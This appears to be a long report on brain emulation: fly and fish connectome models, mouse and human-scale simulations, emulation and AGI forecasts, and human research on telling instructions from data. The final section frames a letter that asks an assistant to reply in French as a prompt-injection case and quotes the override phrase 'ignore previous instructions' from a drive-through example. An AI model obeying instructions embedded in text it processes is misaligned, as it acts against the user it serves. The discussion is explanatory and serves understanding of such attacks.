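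They added very little to the wiring, as Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same threshold, resting voltage and delays. If $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, the strength of the connection is

$$w_{ij} = k\, s_j\, A_{ij}.$$

Here $s_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ excites its targets and $-1$ if it inhibits them. Software had inferred this sign from how the synapses looked in the electron micrographs. The constant $k$ is the same for the whole brain, and the researchers set it by trial and error.

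To test the model, the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. It reached the neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, as it would in a real fly. They also reproduced part of the circuit for grooming. Schons reports that the activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The researchers adjusted only one constant, which set the strength of all the connections, so most of this result must come from the wiring.

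But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with the feeding response. The model has no hunger or hormones, and it can't learn, fly or sing. Flies may also be easier to model than mammals. Mineault points out that fly brains vary little between individuals and that wiring determines much of a fly's behaviour, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. Reading a letter is a learned skill, so this kind of model may work much less well for language than for a fly's feeding reflex.

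### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks, cleans its antennae and eats banana while dots representing its brain light up. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* quotes the co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it "a copy of a biological brain".

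The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), supports a much smaller claim. The engineers connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons.
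2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The software reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the command, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

These controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model does not coordinate the legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and their signals pass through the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. Eon used a few descending neurons and no nerve cord. Andregg said in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that the engineers couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body of the mapped fly. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect speed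 or turning. They describe the activity in the visual system as "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

The main objection is that the body model could produce the same video with almost any brain. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the connectome with a short set of rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The non-profit Carboncopies similarly argues that the body model would turn even a noisy, badly timed signal into a step.

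Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington built a deliberately absurd model to demonstrate the problem. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body through an artificial network. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, thinks any random network connected this way might also produce a walking fly.

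The comparison with Eon is inexact. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the brain to the body, while Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. Brunton's group also hadn't tried a random or shuffled network, a test that a reviewer for the journal eLife asked for. Another reviewer pointed out that the worm's circuits can produce rhythms themselves, which might help with walking. So the experiment is good evidence that we can learn little about a brain model from lifelike walking, but it does not prove that Eon's brain model contributes nothing.

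Eon could test the wiring's contribution by shuffling the connections and seeing whether the behaviour changes. It could also look for activity known from real flies, such as the pattern that tracks the fly's heading by moving around a ring of neurons as the fly turns.

News reports also gave a figure of 95 percent. Futurism describes it as the earlier brain model's accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, while Gizmodo describes it as a match between virtual and real neural firing. Either way, it does not measure how well the embodied fly works.

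Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model. Andregg has argued that there are different levels of uploading. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that, by that standard, Shiu's 2024 model was a partial upload before it had a body. Eon joined existing models of a brain and a body into a working loop, which is useful engineering, but its own account does not support the claim of an upload.

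### The complete male fly

Some of the anatomy that Eon lacked is now available. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners. It is the largest brain map so far, with 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. About 33,000 of them are in the nerve cord. Modellers can now try to run signals from the brain through the real leg circuits, but they still have to connect those circuits to a virtual body.

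Soon after the release, people posted videos of virtual flies playing the games Beat Saber and Doom. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most had no working loop from sensation to movement. The author of the Beat Saber video said that the fly had learned a single track and failed on others. In other projects, a flexible trained network produced the behaviour and the connectome was irrelevant. Mineault considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

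### The zebrafish

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fly, but it is a vertebrate and its brain is transparent. For the ZAPBench dataset, Lueckmann and colleagues recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva about once a second for two hours. They held its head still and showed it moving patterns, flashes and other displays, while electrodes picked up its attempts to swim. They then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Once they finish reconstructing the wiring, modellers will have both activity and connections from a single animal, a very rare combination. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the wiring map in about a year.

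ZAPBench also lets modellers compare how well they can predict the fish's brain activity. They train a model on most of the recording from eight tasks, then test it on the rest and on a ninth task it has never seen. For $N$ measured points and $T$ moments, the score is the mean absolute error

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\hat a_i(t) - a_i(t)\right|,$$

the average gap between predicted activity $\hat a$ and recorded activity $a$.

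One of the first models predicted the whole three-dimensional video of the brain instead of separate neurons. It beat the neuron-by-neuron models when given a short stretch of past activity, but not a longer one. On a task left out of its training, it predicted the next moment better than later ones. Training it first on two other fish didn't help, though a single attempt is weak evidence on whether knowledge can transfer between animals. The model doesn't include a body, the wiring, or how what's shown on the screen leads to brain activity. The recordings are also about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons.

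Vishwanathan and colleagues built a smaller model from wiring data. They mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one larva's brainstem, including the circuit that holds the eyes in position, and used the synapse counts to set the connection strengths in a simple linear model. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position would vary among neurons in 20 other larvae. It covers one function and about 2.4 percent of the brain.

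### The mouse

Nobody has yet mapped all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. The largest densely reconstructed piece, from a project called MICrONS, is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, which software detected. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. As with the zebrafish, researchers recorded activity in the same tissue before slicing it. The mouse watched videos during the recording. MICrONS is a dataset for building and testing models rather than a model itself.

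The largest detailed model covers the whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The Allen Institute and Japanese researchers ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku (Dueweke, 2025). Each neuron has a branching shape divided into many compartments, which makes the cells much more realistic than those in Shiu's fly model. The wiring is less realistic because no complete map of a mouse cortex exists, so the researchers generated it from databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions.

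Dueweke calls the result a "virtual copy" of a mouse cortex, but it does not copy any particular mouse's cortex. The simulation shows the cortex at rest, and Dueweke does not report that it reproduced any behaviour or was tested against recordings. It also leaves out the rest of the brain and the body. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, calls it a technical feat and "only the first step". The developers hope to use it to study how seizures or damage from Alzheimer's disease spread, which may not require an exact copy.

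### Networks the size of a human brain

The best-known attempt to simulate a human brain was the Human Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram launched in 2013 with a promise of about 1 billion euros from the European Union. Many researchers thought the goal unrealistic from the start, and after protests the project shifted towards building brain atlases and computing tools. It ended in 2023, having spent about 600 million euros without simulating a human brain. According to Asterisk, the project left a lasting stigma on brain simulation.

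Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai came closest to the original goal in size. In 2024 they ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate. Schons explains that the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, and that such a scan is far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. They compared the model's activity with fMRI signals from a resting brain, which could not show whether individual neurons behaved correctly.

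The Jülich Research Centre in Germany plans to run a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on its supercomputer JUPITER. In the technical paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) give that size as a projection for JUPITER, which they call an upcoming machine. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes as if the team had already shown such a network running there, which the paper does not support.

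Their scaling test ran on a different supercomputer, Leonardo, with up to 1,024 chips. Each chip held 225,000 neurons and 2.53 billion synapses, so the largest run had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. The computing centre's rules did not allow larger runs. To estimate what a larger network would need, the team had four processes each build their share as if the rest existed, and measured the memory and time this took. They did not simulate any activity in these partial networks.

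The scaling test also used random connections, because it tested the software rather than the network's resemblance to a brain. The same paper includes a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in a macaque monkey's cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. The model represents each area by a one-square-millimetre patch and took about 15 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

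The models in this table show how little the number of neurons tells us about fidelity:

| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 | Worm connectome, with fitted strengths | Movement towards a chemical |
| Shiu's fly | about 140,000 | Connectome of one fly | Activity for feeding and grooming |
| Fugaku mouse cortex | almost 10 million | Databases of cells and pathways | Cortex at rest |
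| Jülich scaling test | 230 million | Random | Nothing specific to a brain |
| Fudan human brain | 86 billion | Estimated from an MRI scan | fMRI signals at rest |

Zanichelli and colleagues rate a model's biological detail on seven scales, and the share of the brain's neurons it includes is only one of them. The others cover the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail of each neuron, chemical modulation and timing. To rate high on these scales, a model would need verified connections, synapses that grow and disappear, and neurons divided into compartments. The Fudan model includes all the neurons, but nobody has verified its wiring. Golosio and colleagues add that its software, the Digital Brain, does not store information about individual synapses.

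Size may still matter for some questions. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich project, argues that large networks can do things that small ones can't. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex replies that simulating a network as large as a brain doesn't amount to simulating the brain. For language, Nowotny's objection is decisive at present, because nobody has measured the synaptic strengths that hold a person's vocabulary and grammar, or taught these networks a language. If given a letter, they would produce spikes but couldn't summarise it.

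### Predicting activity instead of copying the brain

Another approach is to train an artificial network on recordings until it predicts brain activity, without trying to reproduce the cells. Such a model is often called a digital twin. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Nature, 2025), Wang and colleagues trained one on a total of about 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice watching film clips.

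The model predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of images that were not in its training data, such as moving dots. It adapted to new mice with little extra training. When the researchers applied it to the MICrONS mouse, what it had learned about each neuron's responses helped to predict the neuron's type and some of its connections. This is evidence that a model that predicts brain activity can also capture something about the brain's structure.

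The predictive model is still not an emulation, because the calculations inside its network need not correspond to anything in the cortex. If researchers silenced one type of cell in the mouse, they could silence the same cells in an emulation and follow the effects through the circuit. The predictive model has no such cells to silence, and it was not trained on recordings made with those cells silenced, so it might well predict the wrong response.

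Long predictions also require a great deal of data. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of network to predict the worm's neural activity. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. With the type of network that benefited most from extra data, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. If $D$ is the amount of data, the error $E$ therefore falls as

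$$E \propto D^{-\log_2 1.57} \approx D^{-0.65}.$$

Thirty times as much data would cut the error in predicting a worm's neural activity to about a ninth. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 time steps ahead instead of 20 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Those predictions would cover about two minutes of activity in an animal with 300 neurons, and the model would not include what the worm senses or does.

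Stanford has an initiative to build digital twins of the human brain (The Transmitter, 2 November 2026), but it is unclear whether anyone can collect suitable data. Wang and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons at a time in genetically modified mice. In people, surgeons' probes record only about a hundred neurons, and only briefly. A twin trained on fMRI data would learn to predict fMRI signals, which could be useful in medicine but would not reveal the activity of single cells.

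Even an accurate human twin might not be able to do the secretary's job. A model could predict which parts of the brain become active as the secretary reads the choir's letter, but be unable to write the summary or decide whose request to follow. Some of the best predictors of the brain's response to text are language models, which can write the summary, though they may write it in French.

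## When do forecasters expect a human brain to be emulated?

Nobody has emulated even a worm, so forecasters have no past emulations to extrapolate from. They have relied on computer models, surveys and personal judgement, and their central estimates range from the late 2040s to 2125. The estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the science, and partly because they have been predicting different things under different conditions.

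### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, split the problem into parts and guessed how long each would take. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, works out what follows, and repeats this many times. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In each one, the program does the following:

1. It picks a level of biological detail, most often one close to detailed electrophysiology (models that track ion channels and currents). This determines the computing power $C$ that an emulation needs.
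2. It picks a hardware budget $B$ between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. It picks a future for computing. Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to random samples of historical data, which gives the computing power per dollar, $M(t)$, in each year $t$. The hardware is ready in the first year when $M(t)\,B \ge C$.
4. It picks a year within three decades of 2014 when research on scanning brains and interpreting the scans begins in earnest.
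5. It picks how long that research takes. Scanning takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The time needed to turn a scan into a working model is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The emulation arrives when the slowest part is ready:

$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max\left(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}}\right).$$

The median date is 2064. A quarter of the dates fall before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and the chance of an emulation before 2040 is only 2.4 percent. (Some later writers credit the 2064 figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, but it comes from this paper.)

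Those dates cover only the scenarios in which an emulation arrives. In the other 20 percent of scenarios, computing power levels off before emulation becomes feasible. If those are included, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent between 2064 and 2080. Sandberg warns against treating the 20 percent as a serious estimate of whether emulation is possible.

The result depends heavily on the curve assumed for computing power. When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curves with plain exponential ones, which follow the slower long-run trend instead of the speed-up after 2000, the median moved to 2115. An older dataset moved it to 2059, but about half of the scenarios never produced an emulation. Sandberg says the predictions need "a great deal of salt" because the model mostly combines his own guesses.

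Some of those guesses are now out of date. Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Tens of thousands of today's AI chips could probably store and run a fairly detailed model of a human brain, so hardware is now much less likely to come last. Removing it from the formula can only make the dates earlier. But the model leaves out the cost of scanning, which could be far higher than the cost of the computers.

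The formula may also leave out a slow technology. Alstott (2014) pointed out in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on. Because emulation has to wait for the slowest of these, adding a missing technology to the formula can delay the predicted date but never bring it forward.

### What neuroscientists expect

The latest median forecast comes from the largest survey, *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), which collected answers from 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on how the brain physically stores memories, and the other 279 had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Response rates were only 12 percent in the first group and 7 percent in the second, and about a quarter of those who began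 did not finish. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on emulation had no particular reason to reply.

The researchers asked respondents for the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one human, and asked the same about mice and worms. The median answers were 2075, 2125 and 2200 for a human, 2045, 2065 and 2095 for a mouse, and 2035, 2045 and 2055 for a worm. These ranges show how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed with one another.

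The date of 2125 is also less precise than it looks, because respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Someone whose estimate was 2112 would have chosen 2125.

The definition required an emulation's behaviour to be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based", so neither a generic human brain nor a frozen model would qualify.

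Respondents also estimated the chance that an emulation could, in theory, reproduce a dead animal's long-term memory from a perfectly preserved brain and a complete map of its structure. The median estimate was 40 percent if researchers also had recordings of brain activity from other members of the same species. With recordings from the same animal before its death, the median rose to 62 percent. The 40 percent case is closer to what researchers could hope for with a person, since nobody can record a whole human brain.

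The respondents behind these medians were divided. On the easier question of whether a preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some memories, their median probability was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. Specialists in memory gave a lower median than the conference group, 30 percent against 50, though the difference could be due to chance. Over 70 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths. Respondents disagreed on how much molecular detail a scan would have to capture, so even people who share that view of memory could expect very different dates.

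### Schons and the Allen Institute

Schons gives much earlier dates. After dozens of conversations with experts, he expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars.

He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic. He writes that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50. Because he allows only for delays, his range for a human brain runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. He doesn't attach probabilities to it, so his late 2040s shouldn't be compared with the neuroscientists' 2125 as if both were medians.

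In an article of May 2026, the Allen Institute described human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and gave the same estimate of three to eight years for the fish and the fly. The article is not independent support for Schons's forecast, because it presents the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, a project Schons led, and one of the institute's investigators is a co-author.

### Forecasting sites and the survey on digital minds

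Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) collects dates from the public. In October 2025 the estimate from 173 forecasters was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. Forecasting sites do best when they can score answers and reward accuracy, but nobody can score most of these answers for decades, so forecasters have little reason to update them.

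A play-money market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, stood at 38 percent. The number is weak evidence because very few people had traded in the market. The question's wording is more useful because it specifies that there is no AGI, which most of these forecasts leave open.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, about computers capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that such a "digital mind" would exist by 2050. The median estimate that the first one would be a brain simulation was only 15 percent, compared with 50 percent for a machine learning system. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be conscious in principle, but doubted that one would come soon.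 Some cited the Human Brain Project's failure to meet its goals. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

Metaculus users are more sceptical still. In *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), 434 forecasters put the chance at 1 percent. The two figures are compatible because a machine could reach human-level intelligence without being conscious, in which case a brain simulation might still be the first digital mind, years after the first human-level AI.

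| Forecast | Method | What it predicts | Conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Model with 100,000 scenarios | First human emulation | One arrives eventually; hardware costs at most $1 billion | Median 2064; middle half 2053 to 2080 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Survey of 312 neuroscientists | Emulation that behaves just like the brain it copies | None about funding or AI | 10% by 2075, 50% by 2125, 90% by 2200 |
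| Schons | Judgement based on interviews and trends | Generic human emulation | A fly or fish emulation succeeds; tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Allen Institute | Summary of the report Schons led | Human emulation | Unprecedented funding | "A few decades" |
| Metaculus | 173 forecasters | Human brain emulated "in full" | None in the question's title | November 2073 |
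| *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* | Very small play-money market | Emulation that appears to behave like a human brain | No human-level AI first | 38% before 2053 |
| Caviola and Saad | Survey of 67 experts | Brain simulation as the first digital mind | None | 15%, no date |

### Why the dates are so far apart

Forecasters disagree even about the smallest animals. Schons expects an emulated fly or fish by 2034 at the latest, while the typical neuroscientist gave only even odds of an emulated worm by 2045. This part of the dispute should be settled fairly soon. Schons's later dates assume that someone will have a well-tested emulation of a small brain by the mid-2030s, so they will no longer apply if nobody does.

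The forecasts differ mostly over the step from a mouse brain to a human one, for which Schons allows 10 to 20 years and the neuroscientists allowed 60. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and Schons relies on the speculative idea of inferring neurons' activity from a dead brain. Anyone who doubts that this will work has good reason to add several decades to Schons's estimate.

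The two forecasts are also about different achievements. The survey was about copying one particular brain, while Schons expects a generic emulation, which would first have to learn a language. If a human upbringing takes 20 years, an emulation running at five times human speed would need another four years before it could work as a secretary.

That assumes the emulation can learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer djbinder, interprets Schons's forecast as describing a frozen model, which cannot learn. This interpretation may be unfair to Schons, who includes plasticity among the parts any viable emulation must have. But he doesn't explain how researchers would discover the rules of learning by the late 2040s.

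The forecasts also differ in their assumptions about funding. Schons's dates require about $100 million for the small animals, then $1 billion, then tens of billions. djbinder estimates that the world spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on emulation, with fewer than 500 people working on it. Schons is describing what a well-funded programme might achieve, whereas the neuroscientists were predicting what would actually happen and had to allow for the possibility that the money would not be provided.

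Finally, the forecasters differ in how much they expect AI to help. Schons thinks AI will greatly speed up some stages but doubts that the gains will multiply, because the work involves dozens of sequential steps, many of them physical. The neuroscientists answered in 2024 and received no instructions about what to assume. Sandberg's model has no term for AI.

### Is a brain model a century away?

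The guess that a model of the brain is a century away nearly matches the neuroscientists' median of 99 years from now. That guess is reasonable for a faithful copy of a particular person, but it is much too late as the earliest plausible date, since the same neuroscientists typically gave a 10 percent chance by 2075. The central dates from Sandberg and Metaculus are only about 40 to 50 years away.

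Past predictions give little reason to trust any of these dates to within a decade. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisited a 2014 collection of essays about where neuroscience was heading and concluded that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology". The errors have gone in both directions. David Dalrymple was far too optimistic about the worm, while Schons thought the idea of emulating a human brain absurd as recently as 2023.

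The guess's weakest assumption is about AI. A brain model would take a century only if AI gave neuroscientists little help during that time or people lost interest in building one. Current forecasts of AGI make the first condition hard to believe.

### Will AGI come first?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. The large survey of AI researchers it cites has a later median, 2047, for machines that outperform people at every task. That median was 13 years earlier than it had been the year before. The surveyed researchers didn't expect the full automation of labour until 2116, which shows how much the forecast date depends on how AGI is defined.

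The most recent statements from AI developers give earlier dates. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported, in *'It's Soon'*, that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI, so they have unusually good information but also an interest in seeming close.

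If Hassabis is right, AGI will arrive about 20 years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. The survey median for AGI, 2047, is the same as Schons's date. Emulation would come first only if the latest of these AGI forecasts is too early or the earliest emulation forecast is too late. A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities could, by definition, distinguish requests in a letter from requests by its user, so if AGI comes first, developers will have built this ability without emulating a brain.

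### How soon after AGI could an emulation follow?

AGI could also make every date in the table obsolete by doing the research itself. djbinder argues that even then an emulation would take roughly a year or more. Very capable AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write software almost immediately, but somebody would still have to grow cells, prepare tissue and run microscopes. The essay divides this physical work into three steps:

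1. **Finding the rules of learning (3 to 12 months).** Researchers grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure how they change. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. The project needs at least two batches, one to work out the rules and one to check them.
2. **Testing on a mouse (2 to 4 months).** Researchers scan a mouse's brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's. If they missed an important molecule, they have to start again with another mouse.
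3. **Scanning a human brain (2 to 4 months).** Technicians prepare the tissue, which takes several weeks however many of them there are, and then image it on thousands of microscopes at once.

The steps would take 7 to 20 months in total if done strictly in order. Allowing for some overlap, djbinder estimates about six months in a very optimistic case and more than twelve in a realistic one.

Four months looks too short for the human scan. Even a fast scan might need 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in four months would take 48,000 microscopes. At today's prices of $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost between $8 billion and $12 billion. Factories would have to build them during the first two steps, and nobody has made nearly that many such instruments. At the scanning rate researchers have demonstrated, a four-month scan would take 2.7 million microscopes.

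The estimate for the rules of learning is the least certain, because nobody knows how many measurements they require. djbinder estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Rules from two successful batches in a dish might also fail in a whole brain, and finding that out could add weeks. AI might avoid some of this by simulating synapses molecule by molecule, but each simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

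Other considerations point to a shorter delay. Laboratories could have mature neurons ready before AGI arrives. If AGI takes until the 2040s and Schons is right about the mouse, much of the testing will already be done. An AI might also find a faster way to scan. djbinder doubts this, because any method has to extract petabytes of detail from deep inside the tissue, but admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives. The estimate shows how long known methods would take, but it doesn't rule out faster ones.

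djbinder's calculation also starts from a superintelligent AI that removes every intellectual obstacle, while the "Minimal AGI" that Legg expects might be far less capable. The delay after AGI would then include the time needed to get from one to the other. People would also have to decide to spend billions of dollars on the project and agree on the ethics of running a copy of someone's mind. A year is therefore closer to a minimum than a prediction.

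Summarising the choir's letter would require less than djbinder has in mind, and a frozen copy of one literate adult might be able to do it. The other two steps take four to eight months without the first, and the longest wait might be for the microscopes.

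## How well do people tell instructions from data?

The argument for modelling the brain starts from the claim that some people can reliably distinguish instructions they should act on from text they should treat only as information. This ability consists of two skills, and people seem to be much better at one than the other.

One skill is noticing that an instruction in a text is meant for somebody else. A translator working on a washing machine manual translates "press the red button" without trying to follow it. A proofreader corrects the spelling of a ransom note in a detective novel without acting on its demands. People do this so reliably that anyone who failed would seem to be joking or ill.

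The other skill is judging whether someone who gives you an instruction has the authority to give it. An accounts clerk who gets an email from "the finance director" demanding an urgent payment knows that it is an instruction, but has more difficulty telling whether the director really sent it. People get this wrong often enough for many fraudsters to make a living from it.

Because the choir secretary doesn't pretend to be the employer, the choir's letter mostly tests whether the assistant notices that the request for French has nothing to do with the summary.

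### Why a drive-through worker keeps the cash drawer shut

In their January 2026 essay, Schneier and Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a double cheeseburger and large fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker will make the burger but refuse to hand over the money, because a customer has authority over the order but not over the cash. Both requests came from the same person, so the worker can't be sorting them by speaker alone.

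Schneier and Raghavan attribute the refusal to three layers of defence. People have general instincts about tone, motive and risk, which make them especially careful about anything costly or irreversible. They also learn from dealing with others, because they remember who has helped and who has cheated. The restaurant also trains its staff in procedures, approvals and when to call a manager. In addition to these layers, the essay describes an "interruption reflex" that makes people stop following the routine and think again when something feels wrong.

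This account is plausible, but it comes from an essay that gives no error rates. It also implies that part of the worker's reliability comes from the restaurant, since a worker who is unsure can ask the boss. The essay includes the counterexample of a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s claiming to be a police officer and, over long calls, persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Schneier and Raghavan note that successful scams are often slow. A gradual approach may never produce an odd moment that would make the victim stop and think.

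Professional training doesn't reliably prevent this. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone nurses on 22 hospital wards and order twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give it before a researcher stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 predicted that they would refuse. People are poor judges of how they would respond to an apparent authority, which is a reason to doubt a confident "of course not" in response to the drive-through example.

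The nurses' behavior also depended heavily on the situation. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose.

### Reading an instruction without carrying it out

People can't simply choose not to read a word in front of them. In 1935 the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop asked students to name the ink colours of 100 colour words that didn't match their ink, such as "red" printed in green. They took about 110 seconds on average, compared with 63 seconds for 100 plain coloured squares. The students were slower with the words, but they could still name the ink colours.

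The assistant who reads the choir's letter similarly understands "Reply in French" as a request before setting it aside, so whatever keeps people from obeying the letter has to work on text they have already understood.

Research on how people follow new instructions supports this. *Rapid instructed task learning* (Cole, Laurent and Stocco, 2012) reviews the human ability to perform a new task correctly on the first attempt after hearing it described. A macaque monkey can need weeks or months to learn a simple matching task that a person can do immediately. The human ability depends on the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the sides of the front of the brain. Some patients with damage there have normal language and appear to understand and remember an instruction, but can't carry it out.

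So the brain can represent an instruction without adopting it as a task. In 1983, the French neurologist François Lhermitte described something like the opposite fault in patients with frontal lobe damage. They picked up and used objects he placed in front of them, although he had not asked them to.

Healthy people show the same division. If someone has prepared to press a left-hand key whenever a certain picture appears, the picture can trigger that response even during a different task. In the experiments reported in *Instruction-based task-rule congruency effects* (2012), merely holding the rule in memory did not have this effect.

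Muhle-Karbe, Duncan and colleagues, in *Neural Coding for Instruction-Based Task Sets in Human Frontoparietal and Visual Cortex*, looked for the difference in the brain. They scanned 23 people with functional MRI in the following task:

1. A screen showed two new pictures, either faces or houses, and assigned one to the index fingers and the other to the middle fingers.
2. The screen went blank for a few seconds.
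3. In some blocks of trials, one of the pictures then appeared and the participant had to press with the assigned fingers. In other blocks a second set of assignments appeared, and the participant only had to say whether it matched the first.

The researchers then tested whether software could use brain activity during the blank interval to identify which kind of instruction the person had seen. When people only had to remember the instruction, the software succeeded with activity from some visual and parietal areas, towards the back of the brain. When they were preparing to act, it also succeeded with activity from frontal and parietal control regions and from visual areas specialised for faces or houses. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues interpret this as a "prepared reflex", in which the brain links the expected picture to the response in advance.

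The contrast may be less sharp than that. Sobrado, Palenciano and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of task demands on the neural patterns*, scanned 32 people who read written rules, such as one to press A if a grid contained two vegetables and one fruit, and L otherwise. Rules to carry out and rules to memorise activated overlapping regions and shared a neural code, though control regions seemed to carry clearer information when people were preparing to act. On this evidence, the brain represents an instruction's content in much the same way whether or not the person intends to act on it, without a separate channel for commands. The intention to act strengthens that representation.

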